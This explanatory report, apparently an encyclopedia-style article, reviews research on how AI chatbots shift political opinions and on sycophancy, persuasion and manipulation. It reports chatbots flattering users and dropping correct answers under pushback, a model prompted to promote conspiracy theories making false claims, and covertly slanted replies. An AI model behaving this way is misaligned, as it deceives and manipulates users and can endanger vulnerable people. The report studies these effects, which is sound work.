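# How conversational AI affects political views, mental stability and suicidal behaviour

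## How a chatbot can influence its user

An AI chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known, and Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and many "companion" apps work in much the same way. At the start of 2026 almost a billion people used general-purpose AI systems in daily life, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, and companion apps had tens of millions of users. People ask chatbots about elections, failing marriages and neighbours they suspect of spying on them, and some tell a chatbot that they want to die. Researchers, doctors and courts have considered whether these conversations can change political opinions, cause delusions and other mental breakdowns, or lead to suicide.

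Chatbots may affect political views, mental stability and suicidal behaviour in different ways. Persuading a voter to support a new tax is quite different from agreeing with a man who believes he has a divine mission, and evidence about one may be of little use in understanding the other.

### How a chatbot is made

Development begins with pre-training. Developers train a neural network, a large set of adjustable numerical connections, on billions or trillions of examples of text. They adjust the connections until the network is good at predicting how a text continues. The resulting base model can continue almost any passage, but it does not yet behave like an assistant.

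Post-training turns a language model into a chatbot. Developers give the model sample conversations to imitate, then ask people to compare pairs of replies and choose the better one. They use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores replies, and adjust the chatbot until its replies score well. Engineers call training on these comparisons reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Sometimes another AI model compares the replies instead, using written criteria.

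A company that then builds the model into a product writes a system prompt, a standing instruction that users do not normally see. It may also add a memory, which places notes on past chats or a profile of the user before each new question. A business that rents a model can write its own system prompt, so the company steering a chatbot may not be the one that trained it. Companies also keep updating models after release. OpenAI withdrew one update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts.

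A chatbot can acquire a tendency to please at nearly every stage of training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open models, from base models to finished releases, on multiple-choice questions. When the researchers added a hint favouring a wrong answer, even the base models, which had only been pre-trained, became more likely to choose it, and the effect was stronger if the hint supposedly came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Later training made the models more likely to back down in conversation. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept a correct answer, while every post-trained model dropped it more often than its base model did. More than half the time, the finished models dropped the answers they had been least sure of. Most of these models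 were small and answered with a single letter, so the rates may not apply to long conversations with commercial chatbots.

The usual explanation for why chatbots back down is that human judges like agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues mathematically that if the people comparing replies favour those that match the user's premise, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and training against that reward can strengthen the habit. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found that people only weakly prefer agreement. In three large collections of human judgements, people chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by a margin of 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. The margin was often largest when the user was right. The study did not train a model on these judgements, so training may still magnify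 this weak preference.

Training and memory can also make a model more likely to agree inappropriately. When an AI judge scored replies on a value such as supportiveness or social harmony, a small model trained on the scores agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often, averaged over 20 such values, than when the judge rewarded the opposite. Memory, in the form of a one-paragraph user profile placed directly before the question, had a larger effect. It raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles described synthetic people, so this result shows how sensitive the models are but doesn't estimate what happens to real users.

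Companies have some reason not to reduce a chatbot's tendency to validate its users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that users prefer and trust a model that validates them.

A system prompt can give a chatbot the goal of persuading its user. A tendency to persuade can also come from a slant in the training text, or from post-training that rewards convincing replies.

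### Four kinds of influence

Marta, an invented user, has diabetes and thinks it rather likely (say, 55 on a scale from 0 to 100) that drug companies are hiding a cure.

Suppose first that somebody has given the chatbot a goal. A seller of herbal remedies might write a system prompt telling it to persuade users of the hidden-cure theory, or a health agency might tell it to talk them out of it. The chatbot succeeds if Marta's belief moves the way its operator wants. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar case. Americans named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. With the standard version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points on average when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 points when it argued against it. The model had permission to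 lie. About 23% of its checkable claims were false when it promoted a theory, and under 5% when it argued against one.

Models may also shift users' beliefs when nobody designed them to, as *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) points out. For example, a user asks only which diabetes drugs are new. The reply includes a confident account of how companies choose what to research, with any slant left by the model's training, and the user ends up more or less suspicious of those companies than before. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) summarises some evidence for this kind of influence, an experiment by Fisher and colleagues in which models with a partisan bias moved users' policy opinions and budget choices towards that bias, sometimes against the users' own party.

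Chatbots' ordinary replies nearly always contain persuasive techniques. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated thousands of everyday conversations with five models and found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, compared with 63.4% of popular Reddit comments on the same questions. However, the list of techniques includes plain logical argument and encouragement, so nearly any advice would qualify. The study also doesn't show whether such replies persuade people, because its simulated users had no opinions to change.

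Sycophancy works differently, by supporting whatever view the user already holds. When Marta states her theory, the chatbot tells her she is right to ask questions and adds a few examples of drug companies behaving badly. Her belief may climb from 55 to 70. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains why this could mislead even a careful reasoner, who treats examples as a fair sample of the world. If the chatbot instead picks examples that would be typical if the user's guess were correct, each one seems to confirm the guess, and she grows more confident without getting nearer the truth. In an accompanying experiment, people tried to discover a rule behind sets of numbers. An unmodified chatbot made them less likely to find the rule and too sure of themselves, as did one instructed to confirm their guesses.

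Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for several different behaviours. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists studies of agreement with false statements, approval of a user's conduct in a quarrel, support for existing political views, and failure to question how a user frames a problem. A model could do well on one of these and badly on another. Because agreement can be correct, Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted it as a fault only where the user's claim called for correction or resistance.

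Finally, a chatbot can harm Marta even if her beliefs don't change. Suppose she writes that she is going to stop her insulin and asks how long she can manage without it. The chatbot could harm her by giving a number of days, or by carrying on chatting about the hidden cure when a pharmacist or a friend would have urged her to call a doctor. The same problem is most serious when a user mentions suicide and asks about methods. Researchers would miss this kind of harm if they only compared users' opinions before and after a conversation.

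These cases can be hard to tell apart in practice. Costello and colleagues' participants found the model more collaborative when it argued for the conspiracy theory than when it argued against it, perhaps because they already half believed the theory. To someone who half believes a claim, being persuaded of it feels much like being agreed with. A reader of Marta's transcript could not always tell the remedy seller's chatbot from a merely sycophantic one without the system prompt, which Marta cannot see.

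### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, by fair means or unfair. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, contrasts it with rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves the person free to weigh them. In this account, manipulation does a "process harm" even when it fails, because it attacks the person's ability to reason. It also does an "outcome harm" if the person ends up believing or doing something against their own interest.

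If the remedy seller's chatbot invents a suppressed clinical trial, it plainly manipulates Marta. Other cases are harder to classify, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes several definitions that each miss some of them. One defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, which leaves out guilt trips, since people on the receiving end are often thinking consciously about what to do. Another defines it as hidden influence, which leaves out a teenager openly nagging for a phone. A definition based on trickery covers the invented trial but misses peer pressure, and one based on pressure does the reverse. Some philosophers have concluded that no definition will cover every case.

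Chatbots make it harder to define manipulation as hidden influence. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) asks what must stay hidden for influence to count as hidden. If it is the fact that a machine produced the words, then all influence from unlabelled AI text is manipulation, which seems too broad. He proposes looking at indifference instead. On this view, a manipulator does not care whether the method of influence shows the other person any good reasons.

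That proposal has an advantage in cases where nobody intended to manipulate anyone. A developer might let software try out many styles of reply on people like Marta and keep whichever makes them come back most often. The software may settle on flattery or fear even though no employee chose either. Some philosophers would say that manipulation requires intent, others that it doesn't, and others that the developer's carelessness is enough. True statements raise a related difficulty. The seller's chatbot could tell Marta only facts, all of them about corporate misconduct. A barrister also selects facts in court, but the jury knows which side the barrister is on, while Marta may not know whose interests the chatbot serves.

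Regulators and testers look for different things depending on how they define manipulation. The EU's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative cues in the model's replies and measured changes in belief and behaviour among 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. Replies with more cues were not consistently more successful at changing beliefs or behaviour. Most experiments report an average shift in opinion, which is therefore poor evidence of whether the chatbot used fair means.

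### What each kind of evidence can show

A randomised experiment assigns people to groups by chance. With enough people, chance evens out age, politics and gullibility, so any difference between the groups afterwards must come from what the researchers did. Costello and colleagues also chose people who were unsure about the theory being discussed. If they had compared talking firm sceptics into a theory with talking firm believers out of it, the many differences between those two kinds of people would have been mixed in with the chatbot's effect. The weakness of most experiments is their setting. Paid volunteers hold one conversation on a set topic and answer questions straight afterwards. A few experiments last longer, such as *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), in which 3,160 people used a chatbot over a period of months.

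A case report is a doctor's account of one patient or a few. If Marta arrived in hospital convinced that a chatbot had revealed the cure to her alone, her psychiatrist could record when the heavy use began, what the transcripts contain and whether she recovered once she stopped. Such a report can show that this happens and suggest how, but not how often it happens or whether she would have fallen ill anyway. Doctors also tend to write up the striking cases.

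Researchers also search the medical records of many patients for mentions of chatbots and count what they find. These reviews depend less than published case reports on which cases a doctor thought worth publishing, but they include only people who reached a clinic and whose clinician recorded the chatbot use. It can also be unclear whether the illness or the chatbot use came first, since someone who is already becoming ill may sleep less, withdraw from friends and talk to a chatbot all night.

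A legal complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, sets out one side's allegations before any court has tested them. It is useful to researchers when it quotes private chat logs they would otherwise never see, though lawyers choose the most damaging passages. Sworn testimony and internal company documents are stronger evidence, if the case gets far enough to produce them.

Most of the evidence on politics comes from experiments because they are easy to justify: shifting someone's view on a tax question by a few points does little harm, and researchers can often reverse the shift. In the GPT-4o study, people who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory then had a second, corrective conversation, and ended up believing the theory slightly less than they had before the first one. Randomly assigning people to a chatbot that encourages psychosis or suicide would be indefensible. Akbulut and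 colleagues limited even their financial and health experiments to low-level harm for this reason. The evidence on psychosis and suicide therefore comes mostly from case reports, medical records and lawsuits.

Even without the ethical problems, breakdowns triggered by chatbots would be hard to study in an experiment because they are rare. If chatbots triggered a breakdown in one of every 10,000 users, an experiment with 3,160 participants would probably include no cases. Among a billion users, the same rate would affect 100,000 people.

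## How far a conversation with AI moves political opinions

To measure persuasion, researchers typically ask participants to rate their agreement with a political statement, such as "Britain should bring its water companies into public ownership", on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants then talk with a chatbot instructed to argue for the statement, and rate their agreement again. A randomly assigned control group has no persuasive conversation. Its members may instead chat about something harmless or watch an unrelated video.

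Researchers need the control group because people's answers can change without any persuasion. Some people change their minds because the question made them think, and someone who hastily marked 95 may mark 85 the second time. Suppose average agreement starts at 45 in both groups, then ends at 57 among people who talked with the persuasive chatbot and at 47 in the control group. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two final averages, 10 percentage points, or "points" for short. The same average effect could occur if everyone moved ten points or if one person in five moved fifty and the rest didn't move. Points also don't translate directly into votes, since someone can move from 20 to 30 and still disagree.

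### Policy questions

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind, with 76,977 responses from 42,357 people in the UK, some of whom took part more than once. Participants talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, from immigration and taxation to housing and national security. The researchers gave each model a position to defend, balancing left-leaning and right-leaning positions, and one of eight prompts, which told it, for example, to tell stories, to supply plenty of facts, or just to be as persuasive as it could. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven, or about nine minutes.

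The average conversation moved opinion 9.4 points towards the model's position. People who had disagreed with that position beforehand moved 15.2 points on average, no doubt partly because they had more room to move, since someone who starts at 90 can rise by only ten. The researchers also estimated what a campaign could achieve if it combined the most persuasive models, prompts and training methods. They used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations predicted to be the most persuasive, then checked how far those participants had moved. The average was 15.9 points overall and 26.1 among those who had initially disagreed.

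Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message written by the same model instead of talking with it. Conversation moved opinion 2.9 points (41%) more than the message with GPT-4o, and 3.6 points (52%) more with GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model. GPT-4.5's message alone moved opinion by 6.9 points, about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation with that model. People who conversed also spent much longer with the arguments than those who read the message. They may have moved further because the chatbot answered their particular doubts, or just because they saw more material.

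An earlier American paper, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), found no clear advantage for conversation. Generic AI-written messages, messages tailored to the reader and interactive exchanges were all about equally persuasive. However, its studies were smaller, and a difference of three points is easy to miss without a very large sample.

### Voters in three elections

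People might change their minds more easily about water companies than about whom they want as president. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), a companion paper in *Nature*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots on voters shortly before three national elections. According to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the American experiment recruited 2,306 citizens, who first said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Each then talked with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for one of the two candidates. The participants knew that it would try to persuade them. The conversations lasted just three rounds of messages, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), a commentary by Vargiu and Nai that *Nature* printed alongside the paper. The chatbot had each participant's stated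 preference and could tailor its arguments to it.

Two months before the election, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. Sources disagree on how far the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris voters towards Trump. Gabriela Czarnek, one of the paper's authors, put the shift at 2.3 points in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*, and Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports "more than two points". Cornell University's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) gives 1.51 points. By any of these figures, Harris voters moved less than Trump voters. Chatbots that argued for a participant's own candidate strengthened the preference only slightly.

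The effects were much larger in Canada and Poland than in the United States. In the week before Canada's April 2025 election, Lin's team had 1,530 people talk with chatbots that argued for Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre. In the two weeks before Poland's May 2025 presidential election, 2,118 people talked with chatbots that supported Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. In both countries, voters who had opposed the chatbot's candidate moved by about 10 points. David Rand, a senior author of both the *Nature* and the *Science* papers, called this "shockingly large" in Waldron's report. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, he described the American result as "not a huge effect". News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* gives his estimate that about 10% of the Canadian and Polish participants, and 4% of the Americans, said afterwards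 that their voting plans had changed.

The largest shift came in a smaller experiment in Massachusetts, where about 500 people discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Familiarity with the subject could plausibly explain the differences. By the autumn of 2024 most Americans had spent nine years forming a view of Donald Trump, while few people in Massachusetts had probably thought much about psychedelics. Scientific American reports that the people who knew least about politics were also the easiest to persuade. But the experiments took place in different countries and at different times before polling day, so several other explanations would also fit.

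### Chatbots and campaign advertisements

A shift of two to four points is larger than what campaigns usually achieve. Lin's team estimated that their American effect was roughly four times that of television and online advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising realistically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point.

Such comparisons are imperfect because the advertising figures come from separate experiments, with different participants, in different years. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tried to avoid this problem by testing both kinds of persuasion side by side. Their paper covers two experiments with 19,145 people in all. In the first, in August 2025, some participants talked with a chatbot that argued that illegal immigrants should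 qualify for in-state tuition, the lower fees that American state colleges charge local residents. Others watched a 30-to-60-second video of a person making the same case, and a third group watched a video unrelated to politics.

The researchers then measured the share of each group that supported the policy. The chatbots raised that share by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for the advertisement. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 9.4 points of the *Science* experiments, which are on a different scale. On this yes-or-no measure, someone who goes from neutral to mild support counts as a new supporter, while someone who goes from strong to mild opposition doesn't count.

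The second issue was whether to raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour, and the chatbots argued against the increase. A technical fault showed a blank page to the people who should have seen an advertisement, so the researchers used a figure from their own earlier study, in which an advertisement against the increase had an effect of 0.097. Because the earlier participants differed slightly from the new ones, the researchers gave more weight to those who resembled the new sample, which lowered the figure to 0.059. The chatbots' effect was 0.136, or 1.4 times the original figure and 2.3 times the adjusted one. The immigration comparison, in which the chatbots' effect was 1.5 times the advertisement's, is more trustworthy because both treatments ran in the same experiment.

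Even that comparison is between a video of a minute or less and a conversation of about seven exchanges, in which the chatbot typically wrote 614 words. Per minute, the advertisement may have moved opinions at least as much. It produced a shift of 13.5 percentage points, so even fairly ordinary campaign material can have a big effect in a survey experiment if people pay attention to it and answer the question straight afterwards.

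Chen and colleagues ran their second experiment in November 2025 with newer models and no advertisement. This time each chatbot argued against the participant's own view. Depending on the model, the chatbots increased support among a policy's opponents by 17 to 26 percentage points but reduced it among supporters by only 8 to 12, so they were more persuasive when they argued for the liberal side. Chatbots may be better at making liberal arguments, or the conservatives who sign up for Prolific may be unusually open to persuasion. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because each participant's existing opinion decided which side they heard.

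### Chatbots and skilled people

Unlike an advertisement, a person can answer objections. Much of the *Science* team went on to test chatbots against human persuaders in live conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, each participant gave an opinion on one of ten British policy proposals, and a computer immediately matched them with an AI model, a human persuader or, in the control group, a chatbot that discussed a non-political topic. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were typing to a person or a machine.

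The researchers recruited strong opponents as well as ordinary Prolific workers. They held a four-round tournament in which 1,154 people competed to change strangers' minds, and invited back roughly the best tenth. They also hired 56 competitive debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and four of whom had been world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals themselves and spent about eight paid hours on research. The last group was professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of around 10,000 conversations in their careers. Everyone except the ordinary workers could win prizes of up to £1,000.

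| Human persuaders | Number | Human effect (points above control) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points, more than any human group did. Practice and skill helped the humans, since the debaters had nearly twice the effect of the ordinary workers. But even the most persuasive individual, a debater after coaching, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, four points below the AI average in those experiments. Among participants who had opposed a proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person, depending on the group.

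In two four-hour coaching sessions, 43 of the debaters used a tool that let them argue with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. It also showed them how far each of their own conversations had shifted the other person, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. When the researchers restricted an AI to human typing speed and message length, the coached debaters were about as persuasive as the AI.

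Some features of the contest worked against the humans. The platform disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of their replies, so they couldn't paste in text they had prepared themselves. They also couldn't type while they waited for an answer. The AI models had instructions to rely on information, the approach that had worked best in the *Science* experiments. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders relied more on stories, shared values or careful questions. This difference probably didn't matter much, because the human conversations that relied mainly on information were no more persuasive than the others.

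### Donating real money

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI can have sizeable effects on political behaviour as well as on opinions. But the two effects could be uncorrelated, and conversations packed with information, which are so effective at changing opinions, did less to make people act. A chatbot that is good at changing people's opinions might therefore be poor at persuading them to donate money.

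Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in their fourth experiment. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, and asked them to raise money for the same charity. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers told to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. After the conversation, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity and keep the rest.

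Compared with the control group, people who had talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and people who had talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave donated more. This is an impressive result against professionals who knew the charity well, although participants could not see or hear them. The sum at stake was also tiny, and the researchers had only just given it to the participants. Giving away 20 pence of that money is a much smaller step than setting up a monthly payment, and changing one's vote is a bigger step still.

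### How much of the effect lasts

Nearly all of these figures come from questions that people answered within minutes of the conversation, and the effect can fade. In the first *Science* experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again a month after they had talked with GPT-4o, and between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. Among Lin's American voters, about a third of the effect remained after a similar period.

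Changes in other kinds of attitude can fade faster. In experiments reported in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats talked for five minutes with a chatbot about how Republicans think about environmental policy. They felt warmer towards Republicans straight afterwards, but most of the change had gone a week later. The paper describes the remaining effect as faint but consistent, and strongest among the most extreme partisans.

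The longest follow-up comes from the contest between AI and human persuaders. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted everyone who had taken part, and 2,782 of the roughly 4,000 people in the three opinion experiments answered the same questions again. This was five to ten months after their conversations, and in most cases about ten. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

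By the follow-up, about six-sevenths of the AI's effect had disappeared. Its lead over human persuaders had shrunk to 1.5 points, from between four and eight on the day of the conversation. The typical participant's opinion was now close to where it would have been without any conversation, which is important context for the claim that AI is more persuasive than world-champion debaters. The researchers had registered the main experiments in advance but not the follow-up, which leaves a little more room for chance or choices in the analysis to have affected the result. People who had talked with an AI were as likely to return as those who had talked with a person, so selective drop-out probably doesn't explain the result.

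About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, participants received a new £1 bonus and again chose how much to give. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. That may matter less to a charity, which keeps the first donation, than to a political campaign, which needs a change of mind to last until the election.

Still, 1.9 points is quite a large effect to remain ten months after one 14-minute conversation with a stranger. The AI's effect also lasted at least as well as the human one. About 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans', although neither percentage is precise because the remaining effects are so small. Hackenburg and colleagues had some reason to expect the opposite, because the AI's long, fast messages may leave people little time to think of counterarguments, and opinions adopted without much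 thought tend not to last.

None of these experiments tested whether further conversations would renew the effect or add to it. The closest evidence comes from the eight-week field experiment in which a chatbot covertly slanted its replies to people who were using it for other things. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* reports no clear sign that the influence grew from week to week. But eight weeks of open argument might have a different effect.

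### Objections to the experiments

All the participants in the *Science* and human-persuader experiments were volunteers who take surveys for money. Hackenburg and colleagues reweighted their British sample to match the population by age, sex and education, and got nearly the same results. They also cite earlier research in which experiments on paid online workers and on nationally representative samples gave strongly correlated results. This is good evidence that what works better on Prolific also works better elsewhere, but weaker evidence that an effect of 9.4 points on Prolific would be the same size elsewhere.

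Reweighting also can't correct for the fact that these people had agreed to talk about politics. Outside a survey, as Vargiu and Nai note, people hear many competing messages and can ignore any of them. Similarly, Rand says in Waldron's report that getting people to engage with a persuasive chatbot in the first place is a high bar. The experiments estimate the effect of a conversation if it takes place, so estimating the effect on a whole electorate means multiplying that by the share of voters who would ever have one. The eight-week field experiment gives some idea of the difference. Its covert slant moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), about a tenth of the effect of a single open conversation in the same study.

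The conversations were also all typed. This matters less for the comparison with a control group than for the comparison with people, who may be more persuasive when others can hear and see them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent studies that give some reason to doubt this. In one, political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text. In another, high-quality, non-judgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. But neither study tested persuasion in a courtroom or on a doorstep, and AI models can now speak too, so these results don't show whether people or AI would be more persuasive when speaking.

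The human persuaders were strangers to the people they tried to persuade. Most of us get our political arguments from relatives, friends and colleagues, and text messages between friends can be unusually effective. A chatbot that does better than a stranger might do much worse than a friend or relative. People who talk with the same chatbot every day may also come to trust it more than they would a stranger, but participants in these experiments had no history with the AI either.

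The most difficult objection is that participants may have told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear. Someone who rates a proposal, hears it defended for 15 minutes and then rates it again can easily guess the purpose. A control group doesn't remove this problem, because its members chat about a neutral topic and get no hint about which way to move their ratings. If politeness alone moved ratings by five points, the researchers would measure that as five points of persuasion.

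Hackenburg and colleagues answer that politeness could hardly last for months. This is a good argument about the 1.9 points that remained at the follow-up, since few people would remember which side a chatbot had argued for the previous autumn. It doesn't apply to the other eleven points, which had faded by then. Those may have been real changes of opinion that wore off, as most changes from a single message do, or they may have been partly politeness from the start.

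The gap between AI and human persuaders is harder to explain by politeness, because both groups argued for the same proposals and participants could guess the aim equally well, except that the AI's longer messages may have made it more obvious. The donations are a different kind of check because answering cost participants money, but giving a few pence to Save the Children is also a fairly easy way to please a researcher.

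## Why AI conversations persuade

An AI model can write a 300-word reply in under a second, and its training text covers almost every political issue. The leading explanation for its persuasiveness is that it can therefore present many factual claims quickly. Several experiments support this explanation, but results from newer models fit it less well. Facts also seem to be better at changing opinions than at getting people to act.

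### Eight ways to argue

In their *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave each chatbot one of eight prompts:

- **Information:** present lots of facts and evidence.
- **Storytelling:** share personal experiences and build a compelling narrative.
- **Norms:** show that other people agree, especially people who are similar or important to the user.
- **Moral reframing:** connect the position to the user's own moral values.
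- **Deep canvassing:** draw out the user's views and listen to them before arguing.
- **Debate:** combine rhetorical techniques found in debates in the UK Parliament.
- **Mega:** use any, all or none of the strategies above.
- **Basic:** just be as persuasive as possible.

The information prompt worked best, moving opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. The runner-up beat the basic prompt by only 1.37 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt, although both come from research on how people persuade each other. These results fit poorly with theories that people reason mostly to protect their political loyalties, since those theories suggest that appeals to identity and values should work better than evidence. But the experiments tested these strategies only when AI models used them. Deep canvassing may depend on people feeling that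 somebody is listening, and they may not feel that with a chatbot.

The researchers also measured information density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. GPT-4o identified 466,769 claims, and its counts on a sample of 198 messages closely matched those of two professional fact-checkers (correlation 0.87). Prompts that produced more claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.30 points per extra claim. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than ten with the other prompts.

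Each chatbot's prompt was assigned at random, so we can be confident that the information prompt caused the extra persuasion, but it is less clear that the claims were the reason. The prompt may also have made the replies longer or more authoritative, and either could have helped. With only eight prompts to compare, the correlation between claims and persuasion is also very imprecise (an estimate of 0.77, with a plausible range of 0.09 to 0.99). One training method in the same experiments raised persuasion by 2.32 points while adding only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for about a third of a point, so the method must have improved something else as well.

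When Lin and colleagues forbade chatbots to use facts and evidence, the chatbots' persuasive effect fell by more than half, according to the news site PsyPost. Chen and colleagues point out that a model under such a restriction may just argue badly. For example, a chatbot that can't cite facts has to dodge a voter's question about what a candidate's tax plan would cost.

*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* suggests that the content of a chatbot's replies mattered more in persuading people than who seemed to be writing them. The study tested whether chatbots persuade because people trust machines to be impartial. Its chatbots argued against conspiracy theories and other unfounded beliefs, and they were no less persuasive when the researchers described them as experts, implicitly human ones, or made them sound more human.

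### Slowing the AI down

The best evidence comes from the later contest between AI models and elite debaters. The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly. In one version, Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length by delaying each reply by about 92 seconds and telling the models to write about 51 words.

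The models were bad at keeping to a word limit, so the researchers recalculated the length they asked for every day:

new target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the intended average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned sample already collected. If E is 51 and a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of the sample, the new target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words, which would bring the final average to 51. The slowed AI ultimately averaged 55 words.

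Slowing the AI cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12 and reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Participants averaged 6.4 exchanges with the slowed AI and 6.5 with the full-speed one, so people quitting early doesn't explain the smaller effect.

This experiment is stronger evidence than the correlation between claims and persuasion across prompts, because different prompts made the chatbots argue in different ways. Here the AI was always supposed to rely on information and argued for the same ten proposals, and participants were randomly chosen to get the slowed version. The restrictions on speed and length must therefore have caused the drop.

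But the researchers restricted the AI's speed and length rather than its number of claims, so participants also saw far fewer words and waited a minute and a half for each reply. Their ratings suggest that the lost information mattered most. On 100-point scales, they rated the slowed AI's arguments about 12 points weaker and said they had learned about 12 points less, while their enjoyment and sense of being understood fell by only six or seven points. In a separate analysis, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. A cleaner experiment would keep length and speed fixed and vary only the number of claims. Confident language doesn't seem to explain the AI's advantage, because the AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders.

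Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The relationship was logarithmic, so each extra claim added less than the one before. Slowing the AI reduced its claims by 25 and its persuasive effect by 4.2 points, or about 0.17 points per claim, compared with 0.30 in the earlier experiments.

The debaters' persuasiveness is harder to explain by the number of claims they made. After coaching, they made 54% more claims, but that was only 1.6 more per conversation, which implies a total of four or five. Yet they were as persuasive as a slowed AI that made about 12. Either each of their claims was more persuasive than the AI's, or the debaters were good at something that counting claims doesn't measure.

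If more claims do persuade people better, there could be several reasons. Imagine a chatbot that gives someone a dozen arguments for public ownership of water companies. Each argument might move them a little. Or a single argument, such as sewage on the beach where they swim, might account for nearly all of the effect, and a longer list is more likely to include it. Or they may take in very little and conclude that there must be a good case because there are so many arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues' data can't distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters for whether this kind of persuasion is fair, since a person who responds to the number of claims isn't really weighing the reasons.

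### The information prompt in newer models

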